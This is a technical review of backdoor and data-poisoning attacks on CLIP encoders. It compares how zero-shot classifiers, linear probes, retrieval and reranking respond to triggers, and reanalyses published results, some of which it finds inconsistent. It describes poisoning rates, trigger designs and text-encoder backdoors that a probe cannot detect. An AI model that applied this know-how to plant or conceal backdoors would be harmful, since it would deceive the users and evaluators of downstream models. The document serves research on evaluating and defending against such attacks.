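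A gap between the averages can't by itself make the zero-shot classifier and the probe disagree. If all the text embeddings contain the same extra vector, it adds the same amount to every class's score and doesn't change which class scores highest. In the dog-and-banana example, the gap is only 0.14, yet the two classifiers disagree about two of the three triggers because the dog and banana text embeddings differ in the third coordinate, where the clean images are all the same.

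The modality gap therefore makes this explanation plausible but does not prove it. Two encoders whose embeddings occupy separate regions may well spread their classes along different directions. Checking this for two given classes would mean taking the difference between their text weights and computing what fraction of its squared length lies outside the directions in which clean images vary. In the example, that fraction is 53%.

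Liang and colleagues found that changing the gap affects zero-shot results on ordinary images. They moved the image and text embeddings towards or away from each other and rescaled them to length one. The best setting raised accuracy on EuroSAT, a set of satellite photographs, from 54.1% to 56.5%, and on four other datasets by less than a point. Moving the image embeddings adds a different constant to each class's score, much as b<sub>k</sub> does in a probe. It can therefore change both the clean margins and the size of the shift a trigger must produce.

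Researchers disagree about what causes the modality gap. Liang and colleagues attribute it partly to initialisation, since two untrained networks already place their outputs in different cones, and partly to contrastive training, which keeps them apart. A small CLIP model they trained from almost no gap (0.04) ended with a gap of 0.75, compared with 1.30 for a model that started in the usual way. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) simulated an ideal case without the suspected causes, still found a gap at the end of training, and concluded that contrastive training itself produces it. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists several further explanations, including too little training and captions that carry different information from their images, and notes that two attempts to narrow the gap after training could make the model worse at later tasks.

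The gap also depends on the temperature τ. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP at six temperatures, and the gap shrank steadily as τ rose from 0.01, CLIP's own value, to 1. Different fine-tuning temperatures alone could therefore make two poisoned encoders of the same architecture differ in how far their zero-shot classifiers and probes agree.

### The probe's settings and labels

How a surveyor fits the probe can also determine whether a trigger works. Suppose the probe is trained on the 1,024-dimensional features of CLIP's ViT-L/14, using one of STL10's predefined training subsets of 1,000 images. The training features leave at least 24 perpendicular directions unused, and a probe fitted with an L2 penalty gives those directions no weight, so a shift confined to them can't change its answer. Without a penalty, this protection depends on the probe's initial weights. Each step of gradient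 descent changes the weights by a combination of training features, so weights along the unused directions keep their initial values. If those values are random, the probe's response to a trigger that acts along those directions is also random.

Larger training sets leave fewer directions unused, but clean images may still vary very little along some directions. A probe needs large weights to use such a direction, and a heavy penalty discourages them. A trigger that acts along that direction may therefore change the predictions of a lightly regularised probe but not those of a heavily regularised one, even if their clean accuracies are nearly equal.

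Standardising the features can have an even larger effect. Suppose the clean bananas in the example have the features (0, 1, 0.1) instead of (0, 1, 0). A probe on the raw features now gives the third coordinate about a tenth of the weight of the other two, so the trigger that adds (0, 0, 1) to a dog still fails, with a score of about −0.9. Standardising each coordinate, using equal numbers of dogs and bananas, turns dogs into (1, −1, −1) and bananas into (−1, 1, 1), so the probe weights all three coordinates equally. The clean values of the third coordinate differ by only 0.1, so the trigger's shift of 1 becomes 20 standard deviations. The triggered dog becomes (1, −1, 19) and scores +17 for banana. The encoder, the trigger and the clean accuracy of 100% are the same in both cases.

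An attack success rate measured with one probe depends on both the probe and the encoder. *Beyond Native Success* (2026), an audit of backdoored CLIP models, makes the similar point that the same checkpoint can be vulnerable in one use and only weakly affected in another.

The attacker does not choose the probe's labels, so the target class may not be among them. For example, the attacker may target "banana" while a surveyor uses the probe to sort photographs into foxes, badgers and hares. The attack success rate is then undefined, but the trigger can still cause errors. If the encoder maps all triggered images to nearly the same point, the probe assigns them all to whichever of the three classes scores highest there, and most of those answers will be wrong. When the target class is present, adding labels can weaken the attack. A triggered image that would have been classified as "banana"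 may be classified as "plantain" if that label is added.

### What the theory of backdoors assumes

The mathematical results on backdoors mostly concern a different situation, in which the attacker poisons the classifier's own training data. Manoj and Blum consider two roughly balanced classes, a family of classifiers that includes a perfect one, and a learner that picks the classifier with the fewest training errors. For linear classifiers, they show that a backdoor can succeed if the clean data occupy only some of the dimensions and the trigger acts in the others. The learner gives the trigger's direction a weight because this reduces errors on the poisoned examples, and the weight doesn't affect clean inputs because they have no component in that direction.

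*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves an exact version of the averaging argument for linear models. If the clean data have zero mean and zero variance along the direction of the poisoned example, the poisoned and clean models give identical outputs on clean inputs.

Neither result carries over directly to a probe on a poisoned encoder, because the surveyor's training images are clean. In Manoj and Blum's setting, the backdoor works through the unused directions. A probe trained on clean data with an L2 penalty gives those directions no weight, so moving an image along them doesn't change the prediction. To change it, a backdoor in the encoder has to move triggered images along directions that the probe already uses to tell ordinary images apart.

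Contrastive poisoning tends to mix triggered images with clean images of the target class, at least in encoders trained on images alone. *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2023) compared it with poisoning in supervised training, where the network learns from class labels. In the supervised models, triggered images and clean target-class images formed separate clusters, even though the classifier gave both the same label. *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* (2022) had found the same separation in a supervised model with an attack success rate of 100%. In contrastive encoders, the two clusters overlapped. For one encoder, about 31% of the nearest neighbours of clean target-class images were triggered images, and roughly the same share were other clean images of that class.

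Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the absence of labels in contrastive training. A supervised network can learn to label triggered images "banana" even if their features are far from those of real bananas. A contrastive encoder has no "banana" output, so poisoning can only work by giving triggered images features like those of real bananas. A probe later trained on clean bananas will then tend to label the triggered images "banana" too. With a supervised encoder, the triggered images may lie in a region that contains no clean images, and training the probe does little to determine which label that region gets.

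Formal theory is more limited for encoders trained on images and text. *BadCLIP++* (Liang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) proves that triggered embeddings contract and align with the target, but the proof assumes that the attacker controls the training.

### Whether a backdoor must cost accuracy

A backdoor should lower the probe's clean accuracy if the encoder's capacity is so limited that learning a trigger leaves less room for ordinary images.

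Two theoretical results suggest that a backdoor can leave clean accuracy nearly unchanged. Manoj and Blum define the memorisation capacity of a learning problem as the number of sets of irrelevant inputs that a classifier can label arbitrarily while still agreeing with the true labels on ordinary data. In their framework, a backdoor needs some of this capacity, but by definition using it does not reduce accuracy on ordinary data. Peinemann and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for a single poisoned example. Even where the trigger's direction overlaps with clean data, their bound on the change in expected error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the size of the training set.

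Carlini and Terzis tried to backdoor encoders of different sizes. The attack never worked on models with 1 million parameters, worked in only some training runs at 5 million, and worked every time at 30 million. A backdoor does seem to require capacity, but the larger models were also more accurate, so someone choosing among these encoders by clean accuracy would have picked those that were easiest to backdoor. None of the poisoned models had significantly lower zero-shot accuracy than expected, although a probe might in principle have shown a loss that the zero-shot classifier didn't.

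Jia and colleagues provide a more direct comparison. They altered OpenAI's finished CLIP image encoder and trained classifiers on its features before and after:

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, original encoder | Clean accuracy, poisoned encoder | Attack success rate, poisoned encoder |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 82.36% | 82.14% | 99.33% |
| STL10 (ten kinds of object) | 97.09% | 96.69% | 99.81% |
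| SVHN (house numbers) | 70.60% | 70.27% | 99.99% |

All three accuracies fell by 0.22 to 0.40 points, so the objection may be partly right. But the backdoor isn't the only possible cause. Jia and colleagues had no access to CLIP's training data and fine-tuned the encoder for 200 passes on CIFAR10, a collection of very small photographs. Fine-tuning on such images could lower accuracy by a few tenths of a point even without a trigger, and the comparison with the original encoder can't separate the two effects.

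## Experiments that poison CLIP's training and then fit a probe

Carlini and Terzis (ICLR 2022) observed that a backdoor can work on the zero-shot classifier but not on the probe. They trained CLIP from scratch, with a ResNet-50 image encoder, on Conceptual Captions, a set of 3 million captioned web images. Each run made 30 passes through the data and took roughly 100 GPU-hours. For some experiments they used YFCC instead, with 15 million images.

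They tested each trained model on the 1,000 ImageNet classes with the zero-shot classifier, using CLIP's own sentences, and with a linear probe fitted to the embeddings of 50,000 random ImageNet training images, about 50 per class.

### Targeted poisoning and backdoors gave different results

In the targeted attack, one chosen image appears in the training data with captions that describe the wrong class. A single run can contain several such images, so the experiment needed only 32 models. Carlini and Terzis found that with three poisoned pairs among 3 million, the zero-shot classifier gave the chosen image the attacker's label in 40% of models. With 15 among the 15 million YFCC images, the share was 20%. If each of the 32 models counts as one trial, the 95% margin of error on the 40% is about 17 percentage points.

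The probe was vulnerable to targeted poisoning exactly when the zero-shot classifier was.

The backdoor trigger was a small checkerboard covering about 0.5% of the image, always in the upper left corner. Each model could hold only one backdoor, so Carlini and Terzis needed 32 models for every configuration. Testing three poisoning rates took 96 models and about 10,000 GPU-hours. The text gives the rates as 0.0005%, 0.01% and 0.05%, but the lowest must be a misprint for 0.005%, because the figure's caption starts at 150 poisoned images, which is 0.005% of 3 million.

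At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, or 300 images, the attack on the zero-shot classifier succeeded about 50% of the time. Carlini and Terzis write that "it appears" the zero-shot classifier could be vulnerable at this rate even when the probe was not. They plot the attack's success rates against the probe but don't print them, so their text reports a difference but not its size.

The 50% success rate is also ambiguous. According to the paper, the backdoor experiment follows the same protocol as the targeted one, which counts successes by model rather than by test image. The rate could then mean that half the models had a reliable backdoor, or that every model had one that worked on half the images. The difference matters to anyone who downloads one of these models.

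Carlini and Terzis leave explaining the difference between the two attacks to future work. The attacks may differ because the targeted attack is tested on an image that was itself in the poisoned data, so training can move that image's embedding as far as needed. A backdoor has to work on new images and may move their embeddings only part of the way. In the earlier dog-and-banana example, a partial move changed the zero-shot answer but not the probe's.

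### The backdoor z-score

Training 32 models for every further setting would have taken too much compute, so Carlini and Terzis trained eight per setting and switched to the backdoor z-score, a measure that varies less between runs. The z-score measures only how similar the embeddings of triggered images are to one another, so it requires no probe or text encoder.

Write u ⊕ b for the image u with the trigger b added. With the correction explained below, the definition is

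$$z=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{u,v}\langle f(u\oplus b),f(v\oplus b)\rangle-\operatorname{mean}_{u,v}\langle f(u),f(v)\rangle}{\operatorname{sd}_{u,v}\langle f(u),f(v)\rangle}$$

The numerator is the average similarity between two triggered images minus the average similarity between two ordinary images. The denominator is the standard deviation of the similarity between two ordinary images.

The printed formula divides by the variance instead, which doesn't fit the paper's own numbers. Average similarity is 0.78 for triggered pairs and about 0.1 for ordinary ones, and the paper describes this gap of about 0.68 as five standard deviations. One standard deviation is therefore about 0.14, and the variance is about 0.018. Dividing by the variance would give a z-score of about 37, but Carlini and Terzis report scores between 5.1 and 5.9 for their 30-million-parameter models. Dividing by the standard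 deviation gives at most about 6.6, since no similarity can exceed 1.

Carlini and Terzis say that the z-score "directly measures attack success rate". Their evidence is that the probability that two ImageNet images have the same label rises roughly exponentially with their similarity. But two triggered images can share a label that isn't the target class. The triggered pairs with a similarity of 0.78 came from a model poisoned at 0.01%, a rate at which the zero-shot attack succeeded only about half the time. The z-score is also a single number per encoder, so it can't show whether the zero-shot classifier and the probe disagree.

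This limits what their remaining experiments can show about probes, since they all use the z-score. The effect of model size, described earlier, was abrupt, and a model with 5 million parameters sometimes scored 5.4 and sometimes 0.3. Dataset size mattered surprisingly little. With 300 poisoned images, the score stayed about the same whether the dataset had 50,000 images or 3 million. With 75, it fell only once the dataset exceeded a million. The number of poisoned images may therefore matter more than their share, which would make poisoning rates from datasets of different sizes hard to compare.

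The position of the trigger also affected the measurement. When 75 training images had the patch in the same corner, the z-score was 2.5 if the test images had it there too, and lower if they had it elsewhere. A tester who puts the right trigger in the wrong place can therefore underestimate a backdoor. When the patch was in random positions in the 75 images, the score was close to zero, although random placement produced the stronger backdoor with more than 300 poisoned images. The near-zero score is a useful control because it suggests that the patch alone does little to make two images' embeddings similar.

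### Later attacks measured with a probe

*BadCLIP* (Liang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) reports attack success under both classifiers. The team fine-tuned OpenAI's pretrained CLIP on 500,000 pairs from Conceptual Captions, with "banana" as the target class. They poisoned 1,500 of the pairs, or 0.3%, which is thirty times the rate at which Carlini and Terzis reached 50% success. The probe was again trained on 50,000 ImageNet training images.

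| Attack | Zero-shot attack success rate | Probe attack success rate | Probe clean accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BadNets | 96.34% | 0.18% | 64.59% |
| Blended | 97.69% | 0.05% | 64.38% |
| SIG | 80.38% | 0.01% | 64.55% |
| SSBA | 50.28% | 0.02% | 64.53% |
| TrojVQA | 98.21% | 0.01% | 64.56% |
| BadCLIP | 98.81% | 99.14% | 64.38% |

The first five rows cover older attacks, of which BadNets, which adds a fixed patch, is the closest to what Carlini and Terzis did. The difference they observed also appears in all five, and is much larger. The paper gives no rate for a clean encoder, but it can be roughly estimated. A probe that is 64.5% accurate on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images makes about 17,750 mistakes, an average of about 18 per class, so it would wrongly label about 0.04% of the other images "banana" even without a trigger. The rates for the five older attacks are of the same order.

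BadCLIP, the paper's own attack, is the exception. Its trigger is designed to make images resemble real photographs of bananas in the image encoder's features, as well as match the text. A probe trained on real bananas should then classify triggered images as bananas, and it did. The Blended and BadCLIP encoders have the same probe accuracy on clean images, 64.38%, but attack success rates of 0.05% and 99.14% respectively.

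The paper tests one target class on one dataset and doesn't report how many triggered images the probe classified correctly. This is too little evidence for its conclusion that the older backdoors do not survive in downstream tasks.

*BadCLIP++*, the 2026 sequel, repeats the comparison with twelve existing attacks and a new one. On ImageNet, nine of the existing attacks show the same pattern, with success rates from 33% to 99.6% on the zero-shot classifier and at most 1.4% on the probe. Two others, VLTrojan and mmPoison, can't be used to compare the classifiers because they also failed on the zero-shot classifier, with success rates below 3%. The remaining existing attack, BadCLIP, reached 76.00% on the probe, and the new attack, BadCLIP++, reached 87.43%.

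BadCLIP's probe result of 76.00% is 23 points below the 99.14% in the original paper, but both papers report the same zero-shot attack success rate (98.81%) and zero-shot clean accuracy (58.60%) for it. If both papers used the same poisoned encoder, the gap must come from how they fitted or tested the probe.

Results conflict more sharply for BadEncoder, the attack that Jia and colleagues devised. Besides the success rates above 99% given earlier for classifiers trained on a poisoned CLIP encoder's features, they reported high rates for zero-shot classifiers. In *BadCLIP++*, the same attack succeeds 88.97% of the time against the zero-shot classifier but 1.38% of the time against the ImageNet probe. Jia and colleagues, however, targeted a class in one small dataset and trained a classifier with hidden layers, while the later test used a linear probe with 1,000 classes. The later test also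 used a reimplementation of BadEncoder by researchers who were comparing it with their own attack.

### Other datasets and other models

The results are less clear when the probe uses other labels. *BadCLIP++* includes a probe on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and the target was apparently "dog". BadNets reached 23.39% and WaNet, which warps the image slightly, reached 30.81%, though both had almost no effect on the ImageNet probe. A harmless trigger would give about 10% at most, even if the count includes images of dogs, so these two triggers probably had some effect. BadCLIP's 8.06% could reflect a weak backdoor or none.

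A rate can be misleading without a clean reference, as in the probe on Oxford-IIIT Pet, a dataset of cat and dog breeds. The dataset has no class called simply "dog", so the paper counts answers in a related category. The rates for all thirteen attacks run from 55% to 73%, but 25 of the 37 breeds are dogs. If the related category is all dog breeds, a probe on a clean encoder would score about 68%. mmPoison, which failed on the zero-shot classifier, scores 67.95%.

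SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits, has no class corresponding to the attack's target, so the paper reports how many triggered images the probe misclassifies. With the BadNets trigger, the probe misclassifies 86.92% of images, compared with about 41% of ordinary images. The trigger patch covers 0.5% of the image and is unlikely to hide the digit, so the encoder's response to the patch is the more likely cause. The same kind of attack appeared to have no effect on ImageNet. The paper also reports the share of triggered images that receive the most frequent answer. The 5.92% it gives for SSBA is impossible under the stated definition, because the most common of ten answers must account for at least 10%. The figures for this measure need caution until they are clarified.

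The clearest evidence against a general rule comes from other vision-language models. The researchers prepared poisoned data with CLIP's ResNet-50, used that data to poison four other models, and fitted a probe to each. The table shows the results for Blended, which lays a faint picture over the image, and SSBA, which adds a nearly invisible pattern that differs from image to image.

| Model | Clean accuracy, no attack | Clean accuracy, Blended | Attack success, Blended | Clean accuracy, SSBA | Attack success, SSBA |
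|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 66.91% | 65.20% | 0.04% | 65.93% | 0.00% |
| ALBEF | 66.21% | 65.10% | 43.35% | 58.97% | 16.78% |
| FLAVA | 65.59% | 64.84% | 57.25% | 58.09% | 19.27% |
| UniCL | 80.35% | 78.84% | 38.16% | 76.12% | 14.81% |

On the second CLIP model, the older attacks again had almost no effect on the probe, but on ALBEF, FLAVA and UniCL they all had success rates between 15% and 57%. The probe's resistance to ordinary backdoors may therefore come from CLIP, or from this particular way of fine-tuning it, rather than from probes in general. The table has no zero-shot rates for these models, so it is unclear whether the probe was still less vulnerable than the zero-shot classifier.

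These models also offer a rare case in which poisoning visibly lowers the probe's clean accuracy. SSBA cost ALBEF more than 7 points. But the size of the loss was a poor guide to the strength of the backdoor. Blended cost ALBEF only 1.1 points and succeeded more than twice as often. An evaluator who picked the encoder with the higher clean accuracy would have picked the more dangerous one. (The figures without an attack probably describe the original models, in which case some of the loss may come from the additional training and not from the poison.)

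Because *BadCLIP* and *BadCLIP++* share a first author, a ResNet-50 CLIP model, the number of poisoned images and the main target class, they are better read as one line of evidence than as two independent confirmations. Neither repeats Carlini and Terzis's from-scratch training, so they don't supply the probe values missing from the original paper.

### Studies that measured only the zero-shot attack

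In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) came closest to repeating the original training. They also trained a ResNet-50 CLIP from scratch on Conceptual Captions, but had only 2.3 million pairs because of expired links. With a patch trigger and a 0.01% poisoning rate, their zero-shot attack success rate was 100%.

Huang and colleagues describe this as a successful reproduction, but the rate is twice the one Carlini and Terzis reported. One possible reason is that Carlini and Terzis took their captions from the training data, while Huang and colleagues wrote theirs from templates like those the zero-shot classifier uses. A backdoor learned from captions that nearly match the classifier's prompts has an advantage on the zero-shot test, but there is no reason to expect the same advantage under a probe. The two studies also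 used different optimisers and learning rates.

Huang and colleagues fitted linear probes, but only to measure clean accuracy. Across eight encoders poisoned in different ways, the probes' average accuracy over seven datasets ranged from 57.3% to 57.9%, while the same encoders' zero-shot attack success rates ranged from 67.3% to 100%. Adding triggered images to the probes' test sets would have answered the question that Carlini and Terzis left open, and would have taken little extra work after about 100 GPU-hours of training per encoder.

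In these experiments, a triggered training image tended to lie so far from its nearest neighbours in a random batch that a simple outlier test picked it out almost every time. This fits the idea that in CLIP such images match the text "banana" without lying near images of real bananas, unlike in the image-only encoders described earlier. It doesn't prove the idea, because a random batch contains few photographs of bananas for a triggered image to be near.

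In the same study, Huang and colleagues found an apparent backdoor that nobody had planted. Conceptual Captions contains 798 near-identical pictures of a birthday cake, all with the same caption. They searched for a pattern that would make their model associate any image with that caption, and recovered one that resembled the cake. Adding it to ImageNet images fooled the zero-shot classifier 92.38% of the time. A pattern recovered in the same way from a public model trained on a related dataset of 12 million images worked 98.92% of the time. An optimised pattern can fool a model that has no backdoor, so these rates alone don't prove that either model has one. Still, an encoder that nobody has attacked may not be entirely clean, which is a problem for anyone who needs a clean reference encoder.

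*Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2023) has the same gap. It reports probe accuracy on ordinary images, while its attack measurements come from a version of the original experiment that needs much less compute. The researchers poisoned 16 images in a single training run, rather than training 32 models, and counted how many received the wrong label. To test backdoors, they added the patch to 300 ImageNet images. Testing many images in one model gives a precise figure for that model but can't show how much the result would vary between training runs. Results from Carlini and Terzis's smaller models suggest that it can vary a great deal.

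*Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) reports a 100% success rate for a classifier built on CLIP. This result isn't comparable with the low probe figures, because the researchers trained the last nine layers of the image encoder together with the classifier, on data that was 99% poisoned.

In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders*, Yang, He and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned CLIP on poisoned data so that searches for sheep would return pictures of aeroplanes. They used no trigger and did not fit a probe. In one experiment, they froze the image encoder and let the poisoned data change only the text encoder. An aeroplane then appeared among the first ten results for 91.2% of the sheep queries, compared with 3.2% before the attack and 93.6% when both encoders could change. Because the image encoder stayed the same, a linear probe on its features would give the same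 results before and after this attack.

The image encoder was unchanged from OpenAI's release, so no probe on its features could detect the attack. However, the search engine built on the same model returned images of aeroplanes when searching for sheep.

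## Tests of finished poisoned checkpoints across different uses

Most of the experiments so far vary the attack and then measure one or two classifiers. In *Beyond Native Success*, Xiang, Yang and Jiang instead kept the weights of finished poisoned CLIP checkpoints fixed and varied how they were used: classifying images by their similarity to text, training a classifier on the frozen image features, searching a collection, or picking the best image from a shortlist. They call this method Deployment-Interface Footprint Evaluation (DIFE). Because the weights don't change, chance differences between training runs can't explain why one checkpoint scores differently in two uses.

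### The six checkpoints

All six checkpoints start from OpenAI's weights for ViT-B/32, one of CLIP's smaller vision transformers. The main tests use the ten classes of CIFAR-10, with "airplane" as the target class. The familiar attacks are BadEncoder, BadCLIP and a reproduction of Carlini and Terzis's contrastive poisoning. ToxicTextCLIP poisons captions, and Xiang and colleagues' own attack, BadTextTower, puts the backdoor in the text encoder.

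The sixth attack has a confusing name. Bai, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Trigger-Aware Prompt Learning for Backdoor Attacks on CLIP*, also called their attack BadCLIP, although it works quite differently from the one by Liang and colleagues. "Prompt BadCLIP" will stand for the attack by Bai and colleagues, and "BadCLIP" alone keeps its earlier meaning. (In the conclusion of the BadCLIP++ paper, Liang and colleagues claim near-perfect success at a poisoning rate of 0.3%, which overstates their result on the ImageNet probe.)

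### The same weights in six uses

The first two columns of results show the share of triggered images assigned to "airplane", where 1 means all of them. The other columns use measures suited to search and ranking, and the last column shows the change the trigger causes.

| Checkpoint | Zero-shot classifier | Classifier on frozen image features | Image-text retrieval | Classification with triggered text | Retrieval with triggered text | Reranking with triggered text |
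|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BadEncoder | 0.9998 | 0.9996 | 0.0001 | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| BadCLIP | 0.9994 | 0.9992 | 0.0001 | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| Contrastive poisoning | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.0001 | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| Prompt BadCLIP | 0.0973 | 1.0000 | 0.0010 | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| ToxicTextCLIP | 0.0971 | n/a | 0.0009 | n/a | n/a | −0.025 |
| BadTextTower | n/a | n/a | n/a | 0.991 | 1.000 | +0.965 |

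The classifier on frozen features labelled almost every triggered image "airplane" with BadEncoder, BadCLIP and contrastive poisoning. A rate of 0.9992 on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 means that eight were not labelled "airplane". The three checkpoints had zero-shot clean accuracies of 97.64%, 97.06% and 97.62%, respectively. Xiang and colleagues report the frozen-feature classifier's clean accuracy only for contrastive poisoning, where it averaged 97.84% over three runs.

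The paper doesn't say whether these classifiers were linear probes. It describes a "classifier trained on frozen visual features" and mentions linear probing as an example of this kind of use. It also doesn't state the number of training images, the penalty on large weights, or whether the classifier uses features from before or after the projection.

The frozen-feature column also has no clean encoder for reference. The closest comparison is a separate test in which clean image and text encoders together assigned about 9.9% of triggered images to "airplane". A harmless trigger should produce about this rate if the count includes the target class. A rate above 99.9% is far higher, whatever the exact classifier.

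The retrieval column is harder to interpret. Xiang and colleagues take the fall from 0.9998 to 0.0001 as evidence that a backdoor visible in image features can disappear in image-text search. But zero-shot classification and image-text retrieval both use image-text similarity, so the readout alone can't explain the fall. If the query were a triggered photograph and the collection were the ten class sentences, retrieval would be the same as zero-shot classification and would also score 0.9998.

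The retrieval test must therefore differ in where the trigger goes or in what counts as success. The paper allows an image or text trigger for retrieval and lists several possible measures, but doesn't say which ones produced these cells. The result supports the claim that a backdoor that succeeds in one task may not succeed in another, but it doesn't show that similarity scores are safe.

### When a test does not apply

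DIFE separates a failed attack from a test that makes no sense for that attack. Before measuring anything, the tester checks whether the use reads the relevant part of the model's output, whether the trigger can enter through the use's inputs, and whether the attacker's target is a possible result. If the score measures a change, the tester also needs a baseline. If any of these conditions fails, the tester marks the cell "not applicable" and leaves it out of all averages.

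A wildlife surveyor's probe accepts only photographs. If the trigger is a string of letters meant for the text encoder, nobody can add it to the probe's input, so the attack has no success rate. Recording 0% would suggest that someone tried the attack and the probe resisted it. The same rule applies to the earlier case, where the target class is missing from the probe's labels.

Xiang and colleagues don't always mark results "not applicable" when their own definition calls for it. In a search test on COCO, a set of captioned photographs, they instead list a change of exactly 0.000 for BadEncoder, BadCLIP, prompt BadCLIP and contrastive poisoning. These attacks have no text trigger to add to a query, so the queries before and after were presumably identical, and no other result would have been possible.

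In another test, the model had to pick the best match from a shortlist of ten images. The clean model chose the target in 38.41% of lists, and the BadCLIP checkpoint did so in 23.08%. The text contained no trigger, so this drop measures a side effect of the extra training and provides little evidence about the backdoor.

### Swapping the two encoders

To find out which encoder contains a backdoor, Xiang and colleagues combined parts of the clean and poisoned models. Each pair of encoders received the same test:

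| Checkpoint | Both clean | Only image encoder poisoned | Only text encoder poisoned | Both poisoned |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BadEncoder | 9.88% | 99.98% | 9.88% | 99.98% |
| BadCLIP | 9.92% | 99.93% | 9.94% | 99.94% |
| Contrastive poisoning | 9.91% | 99.99% | 9.94% | 100.00% |
| ToxicTextCLIP | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.09% |
| BadTextTower | 0.10% | 0.10% | 99.10% | 99.10% |

Write a<sub>00</sub> for the rate with two clean encoders, a<sub>10</sub> for the rate with only the image encoder poisoned, and a<sub>11</sub> for the rate with both poisoned. The image encoder's share of the effect is then

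$$\frac{a_{10}-a_{00}}{a_{11}-a_{00}}$$

For BadCLIP this is (99.93 − 9.92)/(99.94 − 9.92), or 0.9999. The same calculation with only the text encoder poisoned gives 0.0002. Xiang and colleagues assign a backdoor to one encoder if its share exceeds 0.70 and is at least 0.20 above the next-largest share. They also require a total effect of at least five percentage points. This minimum is necessary for cases like ToxicTextCLIP, where each encoder's share is 0.5 but the total effect is only 0.04 points, so the calculation divides one tiny difference by another.

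BadEncoder's result is expected, because Jia and colleagues alter only the image encoder. The results for BadCLIP and contrastive poisoning are more informative, because ordinary CLIP training can change both encoders. The attacks worked without a poisoned text encoder because triggered images already lay close enough to the original model's text embedding for "airplane" to be classified as airplanes.

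Xiang and colleagues conclude that a backdoor in the image encoder will also affect classifiers that users train on image features. It did in their tests, but the swaps can't show that this holds in general, because they use the zero-shot classifier. In the earlier dog-and-banana example, one trigger changed the zero-shot prediction but not the probe's. The text weights in that example came from a clean text encoder, so a swap would trace the backdoor to the image encoder even though the trigger doesn't change the probe's prediction.

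A patch on an image can hardly work without a poisoned image encoder, because the text encoder never receives the image and can't tell a triggered photograph from an ordinary one. Even a backdoor that doesn't affect a linear probe would therefore probably need the poisoned image encoder in these swaps. A tester has to fit the probe to find out whether the backdoor affects it, since the swaps don't show this.

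### A backdoor in the text encoder

With BadTextTower, the trigger is a meaningless string in a sentence. Xiang and colleagues froze the image encoder and trained the text encoder. They then added the trigger to the "automobile" sentence, one of the zero-shot classifier's ten class sentences. The classifier matched 99.1% of aeroplane photographs to this altered sentence. With no trigger in any sentence, its accuracy was 97.97%.

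A linear probe on this checkpoint would not detect the attack, and it would also miss the earlier one that made searches for sheep return aeroplanes. The largest change Xiang and colleagues found on the image side was about 0.0000002, the size of a rounding error.

The paper nevertheless reports a rate of 0.17% for the checkpoint in "visual-only" use and compares it with 9.71% for ToxicTextCLIP. A harmless trigger gives a rate of about 9.71% when the count includes aeroplanes, and 0.17% is far too low for such a count. The two rates evidently come from different sets of images, so comparing them can't show that either encoder is cleaner.

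The backdoor has a large effect on image search. Xiang and colleagues ran 200 car-related queries on 5,000 COCO images, 250 of which showed aeroplanes. Adding the trigger to the query raised the share of searches that ranked an aeroplane first by 52.5 percentage points. In one search, the highest-ranked aeroplane moved from position 886 to position 1.

In another test, an unmodified image generator produced 500 groups of six clean pictures, and CLIP chose one from each group. The clean model chose the target picture in 24.8% of groups, while the poisoned model, given a triggered query, chose it in all 500.

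A text trigger can work without a change to the text encoder. In a control run, Xiang and colleagues apparently trained only the image encoder, and the triggered sentence still attracted 99.1% of aeroplane photographs. The effect on reranking was much weaker, at 21.5 points instead of 96.5. A probe on this checkpoint uses the altered encoder, but its user cannot enter the trigger because the trigger is text.

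In Xiang and colleagues' reproduction of the ToxicTextCLIP attack, training on poisoned captions did not produce a backdoor of this kind. The model was slightly less likely to put the target first when the query contained the trigger, and none of the seven stronger or different settings they tried made the trigger promote the target in reranking. However, the reproduction was weak even on the attack's own test, where the target was among the first five results for only 7.5% of queries, or 21.5% with the best settings. A more successful reproduction might give a different result.

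### The odd score of prompt BadCLIP

Prompt BadCLIP has a rate of 1.0000 in the frozen-feature column and 0.0973 with the zero-shot classifier. Because of how the attack works, it is doubtful that these rates show a vulnerable probe and a safe zero-shot classifier, which would be the reverse of what Carlini and Terzis observed.

Bai and colleagues leave all of CLIP's weights unchanged. They train a faint noise pattern, which serves as the trigger, together with a small network that writes part of the text prompt after seeing the image's features. With f for the image encoder, g for the text encoder, h for the small network and c<sub>k</sub> for the name of class k, the score for class k is

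$$\cos\big(f(x),\;g(h(f(x)),c_k)\big)$$

Because h generates a new prompt for each image, the trigger can change both the image's features and the class vectors the classifier compares them with. Bai and colleagues report a 99.90% attack success rate and 75.67% clean accuracy on the half of ImageNet's classes they used in training.

A linear probe uses neither the prompt nor the text encoder, so the attack can affect it only through the direct effect of the trigger, a noise pattern, on the image features. Xiang and colleagues measured a success rate of 100% with both the learned prompt and the trigger, 9.98% with the trigger alone, 10.02% with the prompt alone and 10.19% with neither. The trigger therefore had no measurable effect on a classifier with ordinary prompts.

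The 1.0000 cell most likely repeats the result of the attack's own test rather than describing a probe. Xiang and colleagues list that test as "downstream classification" with the prompt and trigger together, and give it the same success rate.

The noise might instead make a trained classifier misclassify images without affecting the zero-shot classifier. But if the reproduction kept CLIP's weights frozen, as Bai and colleagues did, the supposedly poisoned encoder and its clean reference are the same network. They would have the same attack success rate, and the errors would come from ordinary CLIP's vulnerability to that noise pattern.

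### BadEncoder's own tests on CLIP

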